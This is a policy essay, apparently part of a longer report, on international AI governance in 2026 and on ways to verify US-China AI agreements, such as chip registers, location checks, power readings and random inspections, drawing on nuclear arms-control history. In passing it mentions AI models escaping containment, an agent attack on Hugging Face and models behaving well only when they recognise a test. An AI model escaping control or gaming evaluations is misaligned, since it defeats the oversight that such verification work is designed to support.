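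President Trump told the UN General Assembly the next day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Criticism also came from people who want stricter rules. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, who thinks a worldwide agreement would take years while companies did as they liked. He would rather the EU and the American government enforced their existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

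France, which had not signed the September call, held a meeting in Paris on 9 November that produced more specific promises. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first governments to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed, but Google, Meta and xAI were not listed. The leaders of Britain and Japan and the American treasury secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but their countries were not among the first signatories.

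The developers promised to let independent experts evaluate their models, to publish known risks and to have a way to shut their systems down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage that crosses borders. The signatories also want to publish test results in a common format.

The signatories' commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards is weaker than it first appears, because each country's own authorities establish or recognise those standards. If a country's authorities have not established or recognised any, developers there can comply without doing anything. A shared containment standard would give those developers requirements to meet.

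### Canada's board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability board" in September, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with their purpose, and that he discussed it with his G7 counterparts.

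On 3 December, Solomon said the world needed such a body "very quickly", but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it would definitely be created (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). Axworthy, in the same position 30 years earlier, gave other governments a date and a place. Canada could do that again, and it would help to publish a draft too, because governments can't decide whether to join a board without knowing who would pay for it, what access it would have, and whether it could delay a release.

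Canada also has a lot to lose. It sends most of its exports to the United States, and it withdrew from trade talks with Washington in August. When a reporter asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he talked mostly about domestic laws.

### Brussels after the American elections

The EU has more power than Canada to act on its own. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss AI governance, though it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, was pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

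The elections help less than EU officials might hope. The president, not Congress, negotiates for the United States, and a treaty would need 67 Senate votes if every senator took part, 11 more than the Democrats will have. Congress can still hold hearings, pay for American experts to take part in joint tests, or pass a law that matches European rules. Britain may offer another opening, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement when Britain chairs the G20.

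Meanwhile, the Commission has begun to use its existing law. Uuk reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. In an open letter, several campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with every power in the AI Act, including removal from the market, and to support Canada's board. Spielkamp and the diplomats are closer than they seem, because other governments have more reason to join an agreement whose largest member already enforces its own rules.

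### The institutes and the United Nations

The closest thing to a working technical body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes. Nine countries and the EU formed it in 2024 under a different name. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, France and South Korea, none of which signed the September call. The institutes have tested models together and compared their methods, but they have no power over developers, and China is not a member.

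The network could be the basis for peer reviews like those of the Financial Action Task Force. Staff from three institutes might visit a fourth country, check whether its authorities receive accident reports and can test a model, and publish a grade. This would need no treaty, and countries without an institute could borrow the experts. The American institute might refuse to take part, but the others could still review each other.

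The UN reaches the most countries but has the least power to compel them. In July 2026 it held the first meeting of all its members devoted to governing AI, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). In February the General Assembly had approved the appointment of a scientific panel of 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. By late September the panel had published its first brief on a single theme. If the panel can show when a model becomes dangerous, it might reduce the uncertainty that makes countries less willing to cooperate. Countries with neither developers nor testers most need a voice, and they are also more likely to trust the panel than a group of rich states.

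### What these governments control

American frontier developers mostly do not sell in China. If their sales in other foreign countries were proportional to the size of each economy, the 20 countries behind the September call would account for about a quarter of their foreign sales, based on the IMF's figures for 2025. Adding the rest of the EU would raise the share to over two fifths. Both shares are above the 20% in the example, so the coalition may already be large enough to influence a company, but it has no agreement to restrict those sales.

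The Netherlands has more influence over chip production than its size suggests, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in where they are exported. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which control other steps in production, did not sign the September call. Chipmakers could also keep using the machines they have, at least until they needed spare parts. Withholding new machines would therefore slow AI only after some years, and it would raise the price of chips for everyone. It is better kept as a threat than used to punish minor breaches such as a late accident report.

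Data centres give most of these countries little influence. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness*. The United Arab Emirates may have more influence, because OpenAI and its partners chose Abu Dhabi in 2025 for one of their largest planned sites. A host government can demand proper isolation before it allows training on its territory, but the Emirates need American permission to import the chips.

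Governments can give researchers a reason to stay, even though they cannot stop them from moving to San Francisco. Canada and Germany are investing up to $300 million in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit laboratory, to develop a new kind of AI that is meant to be safe from the start (CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026)). That is very little compared with what AI companies spend, but only one team has to succeed. If a safe design performed well, countries would give up much less by joining the coalition, just as substitutes for CFCs meant that countries gave up less by agreeing to phase them out.

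Potential coalition members, in turn, depend on American AI companies. When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June, no European government could do anything about it. The European AI Forum's *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026) criticized Europe for depending on American providers and hoping for the best. A coalition that restricted American AI companies would have to expect Washington to cut off access again or retaliate with tariffs. Members would resist that pressure better if they agreed beforehand to share the cost, and if their hospitals and public offices had a second AI supplier.

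### Leicht's case against middle-power diplomacy

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that efforts to build such a coalition are nearly hopeless. Most frontier models come from the United States, which can regulate its own companies with little help from other countries. The US government would distrust any plan led by China, and both countries are too protective of their models to let a rival inspect them.

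In his view, smaller governments know less about AI than the United States and China, the two countries they want to restrain, and have nothing to bargain with. They also fear losing access to American chips and models. If they propose limits anyway, Washington and Beijing may suspect a trick to help the smaller countries catch up. Since each new advance changes what governments want from AI, a compromise on this year's concerns may be worthless by the time they sign it. He expects agreements only in reaction to a crisis, on narrow questions, and would prepare for those.

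Leicht, writing before the Hugging Face attack, complained that most governments had barely noticed how important AI was. That is hard to say of the leaders who signed the September call. But his fear of losing access looks even better founded after June. The suspicion of a trick is plausible too, because Mistral and Cohere, which signed the Paris Call, compete with the leading American companies. Members can weaken that suspicion by applying the same rules to their own companies.

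Willing governments can make progress by dealing with AI companies directly. Trump refused any global scheme in September, but OpenAI and Anthropic still signed a declaration with six foreign governments in November, and both companies have customers in all six countries. The members of the landmine ban also did a lot of good without the largest military powers, which is some evidence that a smaller coalition can work.

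But a mine ban keeps mines out of the ground in each member country that honors it, while an AI model that escapes from a country outside the coalition can reach every country inside it. A coalition without the United States and China can help its members detect attacks and can penalize carelessness. Leicht is right on the central point, at least for now, that such a coalition cannot stop a training run in Texas or Beijing.

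### A modest first agreement

The signatories could begin with a shared purchasing rule, which needs no treaty or permission from Washington. Each government could promise that, from a fixed date, its public bodies will buy frontier AI only from developers that admit an evaluator from the network of institutes and meet a common containment standard, which would also cover unreleased models. The members would accept each other's evaluations, so a developer would go through the process once.

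The promise could take effect when the members account for, say, 30% of developers' foreign public sales. Below that level, a company might prefer to lose the business. If the promise worked, the members could extend the condition to hospitals, banks and power companies, and later to the whole market. Poorer members would need help to pay for evaluations and more expensive products. World trade rules give governments more freedom over their own purchases than over private trade, but many governments have signed a separate procurement agreement, which their lawyers would have to check.

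American developers might threaten to withdraw their services, and some ministries would find that they depend on them. A coalition should find this out early, while it is asking for something small. If a government signs statements about the danger of AI but then asks for an exemption for its own tax office, the other members learn that they can't rely on its commitments.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of a coalition's progress, because the easiest way to raise it is to require less of members. A more useful measure would be how many contracts members have refused and how many accident reports they have shared with each other.

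## Making an agreement between rival powers checkable

Together, the United States and China could limit training runs in both Texas and Beijing, which no smaller coalition can do. But neither is likely to hold back for long unless it can tell that the other is holding back too. They would need verification, a way to check that a party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. Researchers have proposed many ways to verify an agreement on AI, but few have gone beyond the design stage. In the 1980s, nuclear tests posed a similar problem, and a group of scientists began working on it more than a year before their governments opened formal talks.

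### Why promises are not enough

A country that secretly trained a powerful model during a joint pause could get months ahead before its rival found out, and even a sincere promise from one president doesn't bind the next.

Inspections can show whether a rival is keeping an agreement, but they can also expose its secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals often fail to agree because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit. Governments have good reason to worry about this. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. An inspector at an AI laboratory might learn how to build a better model by reading the code.

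A good verification method shows whether someone has broken the agreement and reveals little else. Private scientists can develop such methods without waiting for a treaty. They can build an instrument, test which violations it misses and what other information it reveals, and publish the results for both governments to examine.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

American officials who opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests had long argued that the Soviet Union could hide small underground explosions. Seismometers, which record ground vibrations, can detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a small one is much easier to detect from nearby. In August 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify a ban.

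Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought scientists could gather the evidence themselves. On 28 May 1986, his group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site. Yevgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice-president, advised Gorbachev and could get the plan approved in Moscow. By July, American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

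The scientists worked under tight restrictions. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each test, so they never measured a Soviet weapon at close range. The American government made it difficult for Soviet scientists to visit Nevada. But the stations showed how well the rock in Kazakhstan carried vibrations. In September 1987, they recorded conventional explosions of between 10 and 20 tonnes, set off for the purpose, which strengthened the case that instruments inside the country could detect very small tests.

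The effect on policy is harder to measure. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American tests for a year, but congressional negotiators later dropped the measure. In 1988, the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, they brought into force a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotonnes, with new inspection rules. In *Catalysts of Change* (2006), the historian Kai-Henrik Barth argues that the scientists helped to make such changes possible. They were also lucky, because Gorbachev already wanted a test ban and gained from looking open. The stations weakened a technical argument against a ban, but they probably could not have persuaded a Soviet leader who didn't want one.

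In July 1989, the same two organisations ran a more sensitive test, taking radiation detectors aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. The Americans could tell that one of its missiles carried a nuclear warhead. But a detailed radiation reading can also reveal how a warhead is built, which has been a problem for designers of warhead inspections ever since. Inspections of AI models would raise much the same problem, because they could reveal how the models are built.

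### What Pugwash contributed

The seismologists could draw on three decades of contact between scientists on the two sides. In July 1957, 22 scientists, including Americans, Soviets and one from China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Scientists kept meeting under the Pugwash name, usually in private, and passed ideas on to their governments.

At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed, automatic seismic stations in each other's countries, so that a nuclear test ban would need fewer visits by inspectors. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three of these "black boxes" and two or three inspections a year. The Americans would not go below seven inspections. The 1963 treaty therefore left out underground tests and banned those in the atmosphere, under water and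 in space, which each side could mostly detect from outside the other's borders.

Pugwash and one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and its members have claimed some credit for the 1963 treaty. Historians have reasons to doubt this claim. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders and the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout, so the leaders might well have signed without Pugwash's advice. Soviet scientists also needed official permission to attend Pugwash meetings, which makes it hard to know when they were influencing their government and when they were speaking for it. Matthew Evangelista makes a stronger case for the scientists in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argues that their ideas could have a large effect in Moscow if a well-placed adviser brought them to the leader, as Velikhov did in 1986. But this channel depends on very few people.

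The treaty also left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. After 1963, the superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out hundreds more tests. An AI agreement that covered only what satellites can see might similarly push dangerous work out of their view.

### Inspecting nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

| Regime | What inspectors can see | Serious failure |
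|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Declared nuclear material and, where a country has accepted a later protocol, other places too | Iraq's secret programme before 1991 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing, since it has no inspectors | The Soviet weapons programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared plants and stockpiles, and any other site if a member requests it | Syria's use of chemical weapons after joining |

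Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The inspectors mostly compared a country's records with what they found at the places it had declared. They regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found nothing seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

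In 1997, the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit other buildings at a nuclear site, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and swab surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. About 140 countries now apply the protocol, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

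Detecting a violation does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In 1992, the IAEA's analysis of North Korean samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors see two suspicious sites, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the convention, thought for years that this was plausible. In the early 1990s, he led a team to the city and showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the laboratory.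 Even honest and capable scientists can be slow to believe that the other side is cheating when they want an agreement to work.

Governments spent six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories, and would miss cheating because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. They might object to data centre inspections for similar reasons, since the same chips can serve customers or train a dangerous model.

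The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest inspection rights of the three. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and they regularly visit chemical plants. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member country. The host cannot refuse, though it can protect secrets by covering equipment or switching off computers.

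No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did might reveal what its spies knew and could expect a challenge in return, and it would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The unused right may still deter some cheating, but it didn't stop Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The convention's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

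An AI agreement could avoid this difficulty by allowing each side a fixed number of inspections a year, which it could use without first accusing the other of cheating. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles at first allowed each country 20 short-notice inspections a year. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left it. These inspectors could do much of their job without seeing how the factory worked. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

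### What can be checked in AI

Software is easy to copy and hide, so most proposals start with computing hardware. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that focusing on hardware makes AI easier to monitor than one might think, because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

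| Method | What it detects | What it exposes | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and counts | Chips missing from declared sites | A country's computing capacity | Companies keep sales records, but governments share no register |
| Chip location checks | Chips moved to another region | Where customers keep their chips | Nvidia has announced optional software |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Little that is not already visible | Yes |
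| Power records | Heavy use at a known site | Capacity and working patterns | Operators have the records, but no treaty requires them |
| Monitoring of training runs | Large runs that a developer did not report | Possibly designs and model weights | Mostly proposals and early experiments |
| Repeated evaluations | False claims about a declared model | Dangerous abilities and test methods | Yes, by consent |
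| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Whatever the staff know | In some countries, but not under a joint agreement |

A chip register would work rather like an inventory of nuclear material. Suppose manufacturers report selling a million advanced chips to a country. Inspectors count 940,000 at declared sites and see proof that 20,000 have been scrapped, which leaves 40,000 unaccounted for. The inspectors would know they had to look for those chips, though the count would not show where they were.

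Existing chip records are not good enough for checking an agreement between rival powers. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The width of that range shows how uncertain the count was. A register of chips would also have to cover those that China makes itself, which American sales records do not include.

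A chip can reveal its rough location by answering a message from a computer in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the computer. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could locate its chips. Chinese regulators had questioned the company that summer about possible "backdoors" in chips made for China, and Nvidia had denied that there were any. The regulators would be unlikely to accept a location check that an American company controlled, so engineers from both countries would have to be able to examine it.

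Large data centres are hard to hide. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the size of American sites, based on satellite photographs and building permits. Its researchers can estimate a building's power use from the cooling equipment on the roof, but they cannot see what the computers inside are doing.

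Power readings can also hint at whether a data centre is training a model. Thousands of chips working on the same training run tend to start and stop together, and Meta reported that this made the power demand of one of its data centres swing by tens of megawatts. A steady reading would not rule out training, because operators can smooth out the swings with batteries or useless calculations, and they have good engineering reasons to do it.

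Inspectors would need closer access to chips to find out whether they are training a model. Belfield describes a proposal to send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with unreported training, and the inspector learns nothing about the work itself. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would later explain how it had trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the saved records. This would provide much stronger evidence but require access to some of the most valuable files in the industry. To protect these files, inspectors could repeat the training on a sealed computer that both countries had examined and that could report only whether the results matched.

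Evaluators could check test results by repeating some of the tests, as long as they knew they had the right model. To confirm this, they could use a short digital fingerprint computed from the model's weights, which would change if the weights did but would not reveal them. If the tested model and the model in use had the same fingerprint, the developer could not have switched models. But a matching fingerprint would not show whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, and evaluators would learn nothing about models the developer never declared.

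Each method has gaps, so an agreement would need several at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches: one built into the chips, two using separate devices attached to them, and three relying on people, such as whistleblowers. A country would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. Baker and colleagues found this promising but noted that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. The public traces that Bollinger and colleagues studied in 2026 could prompt an inspection but not replace one.

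Nearly all of this depends on dangerous models continuing to need huge numbers of chips. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training over many small sites. Negotiators would then have to keep lowering the threshold at which the rules apply, and would have more sites to inspect each time.

### Random inspections and hidden sites

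Inspectors do not need to visit every declared data centre. Suppose a country declares 100, five of them break the rules, and inspectors visit 20 at random. The first of the five has an 80 in 100 chance of avoiding a visit. If it does, 79 of the remaining 99 sites also go without a visit, so the second has a 79 in 99 chance. The chance that all five escape is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32.

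The inspectors therefore have about a 68% chance of visiting at least one of the five. To reach 90%, they would have to visit 37 sites. They could also choose 20 sites at random again every three months. If the same five sites kept breaking the rules, the inspectors would have about a 99% chance of visiting at least one of them within a year.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit a site that has one. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of detecting a violation in a single round falls from 68% to about 41%. The chance also depends on how many sites are used for forbidden work. If all of it happens at one site, 20 visits have only a 20% chance of including that site, and a country hiding a single large training run would probably use just one.

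Random visits to declared data centres will never find an undeclared one, which was the problem in Iraq. Inspectors would need chip counts, satellite images or a tip from an employee to know where else to look, and the right to go there. An agreement with excellent inspections of declared data centres but no way to investigate others might even be harmful, since it would reassure the honest side without protecting it.

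### An international AI agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would check that national regulators held AI developers to agreed rules, and it would help countries share the benefits of AI. He would build it gradually out of the network of public AI institutes, starting with joint evaluations and later trying out inspections of data centres. This order is sensible because the institutes already exist and could learn from small mistakes. He warns that the whole system may take years or decades.

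The missile treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, is a closer model for an agreement between the United States and China than the IAEA, which is a misleading precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both the United States and China as nuclear powers and does not oblige either to accept inspections, although each has volunteered some civilian sites. If the IAEA finds that another country has cheated, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where both have vetoes. An AI agency with the same powers might help them keep dangerous AI out of other countries' hands, but would do little to restrain them.

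Under the certification plan from Trager and colleagues, national regulators would oversee companies, which would keep foreign inspectors out of laboratories. But Washington would then have to trust a Chinese regulator to police a project that the Chinese government might have ordered, and Beijing would have similar doubts about Washington. The plan also covers only civilian AI, excluding systems built under a state's direct authority for its armed forces or spies, because Trager and colleagues expect military limits to take longer. That expectation may be realistic, but the exclusion would let a government avoid inspection of a forbidden training run by moving it to a military programme.

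### A chip agreement

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to give countries a reason to accept inspection. Only countries that followed the agency's rules could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a unique number for every chip and a shared register, then add random checks on who has the chips, and later add security features to the chips themselves.

This would put pressure on a country that wants to build data centres but cannot make the chips. It would work less well on China. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips Nvidia may sell them under licence, because China was trying to build its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, access to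 American chips is still a valuable offer, but it will become less valuable as Chinese chips improve.

Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to pool their frontier training in one joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. By then, China might see the chip agreement as a way of keeping it behind, and would have little reason to open its chip factories to inspection. A register in which both countries recorded their chip production from the start would be a fairer test of whether either was serious. Even if everything else failed, later negotiators would know roughly how many chips existed.

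### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to begin official talks on AI. Bessent said the two countries would work on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little followed from that agreement.

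The talks between the US and China started in New York in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents and kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Leaving out chips probably made it easier to begin. But chips are the part of AI that inspectors could count most easily, so the two countries can't avoid the subject for long if they want an agreement they can check.

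On 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government announced the same arrangements the next day but called them the "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Both texts appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference in names is harmless if both sides mean the same systems, but inspectors would need a much more exact definition. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would require a warning or what it should contain.

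Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would clearly meet the first threshold if it crossed the border, but might not meet the second.

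Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The United States has no such national law for frontier AI. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, so officials in Washington might have nothing to tell Beijing for two weeks. If an incident damages the other country, that country's government can at least compare the date of the attack with the date of the warning, but a model that escapes and is recaptured at home would be easy to conceal.

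On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Both countries could run the same tests on models that anyone can download, so neither would have to show the other its best models. If their results differed, they would have found a problem with the tests before it could lead one country to accuse the other.

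Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military operations unless a human is involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither side had explained how it would work.

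The two leaders chose a promise that is extremely hard to verify. Armed forces keep their command systems secret, and a software change could remove the human from a decision overnight. An inspector who watched an officer approve a machine's recommendation might still not know whether the officer had time to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to humans. The promise may still be useful if officers on both sides write it into their procedures, but it does not show either country what the other is doing.

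The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government seems to have announced any result by early December, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month.

Trade disputes could disrupt the talks because the same officials, led by Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, handle both. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented through data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. The countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security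 Council, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still saw some value in talks that helped each government understand the risks.

### Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists began talking before officials did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, have brought together researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines". For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for research into verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked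 governments to set red lines that others could check.

These meetings resemble Pugwash and share its weaknesses. Their statements don't bind anyone, and it is hard to tell how much influence the Chinese participants have, or how freely they can disagree with their government. But the scientists have agreed on specific dangers, while most official statements remain vague.

AI scientists in China and the West have not yet done anything like the work at Karkaralinsk. They could start with a trial on two ordinary university computer clusters, one in China and one in the West, using old chips and publicly downloadable models. The hosts would run a hundred jobs on each cluster and secretly make a few of them break an agreed limit. Visiting scientists would try to find those jobs with monitoring equipment that both sides had inspected. Another group would try to extract the hosts' secrets from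 the same equipment. The scientists would then publish how many violations the visitors caught, how many compliant jobs they wrongly flagged and what secrets leaked.

A successful trial would not prove that the equipment could withstand a government determined to cheat. A bad failure would also be useful, since engineers could work on the fault before an agreement depended on the equipment. Lawyers in both countries would have to approve the trial first. American restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips are another good reason to use old ones.

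## Preparing agreements before a crisis

Scientists in China and the West could spend years testing inspection equipment before their governments wanted to use it. A disaster might change those governments' minds within days, leaving officials little time to decide what to sign. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding global rules on advanced AI may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too costly. They want draft agreements, contacts and legal powers to be ready beforehand. Countries that have not prepared will probably have to accept rules that others write in a hurry.

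### Four conditions for reform

The case studies in the Chatham House report suggest four conditions for lasting reform. People have to see the event as a shared danger rather than one company's bad luck. Someone needs the authority to decide quickly, and others have to accept that authority as legitimate. There must already be a way to carry out the decision, such as through an international body or an emergency law. The main parties need reasons to keep cooperating once the fear has passed.

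Wilkinson and colleagues add that reform is more likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers about equally. That condition may be hard to meet with AI. If an American model shut down Chinese hospitals, Beijing might suspect an attack, and some people in Washington might see an advantage.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and the Soviet government did not announce the accident until that evening. No treaty required it to warn its neighbours.

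Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July 1986 and by 15 August had agreed on two conventions, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). One covered early warning of an accident and the other assistance. IAEA members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion.

Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces the experts' texts to model agreements that the IAEA circulated in 1967 and to guidelines from 1984 and 1985. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention, but governments expected a treaty to take too long and settled for non-binding guidelines that a later treaty could use (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019). The guidelines saved time in 1986, but they left the Soviet Union with no binding duty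 to report when the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

The drafters made the warning convention easy to bring into force by requiring only three countries to join, and others could apply it provisionally before they ratified it. Each member had to name an office that could receive a warning at any hour. But members promised little beyond reporting "forthwith" any accident that might send significant radiation across a border, and they faced no penalty for being late.

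Rules on the safety of the reactors themselves took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and limited it to civil power plants on land. It has no penalties and relies on members to review each other's reports. At their 2005 meeting, members concluded that every country attending had complied, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Japan was a member when three reactors melted down at Fukushima six years later.

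### The financial crisis

The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and less than seven months later, in early April 2009, the leaders of the G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board. BIS's *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009) says that they built it from the Financial Stability Forum, which dated from 1999. They added members and new tasks, including planning for cross-border crises and running early-warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund. The example therefore shows how fast governments can enlarge an existing body rather than create a new one.

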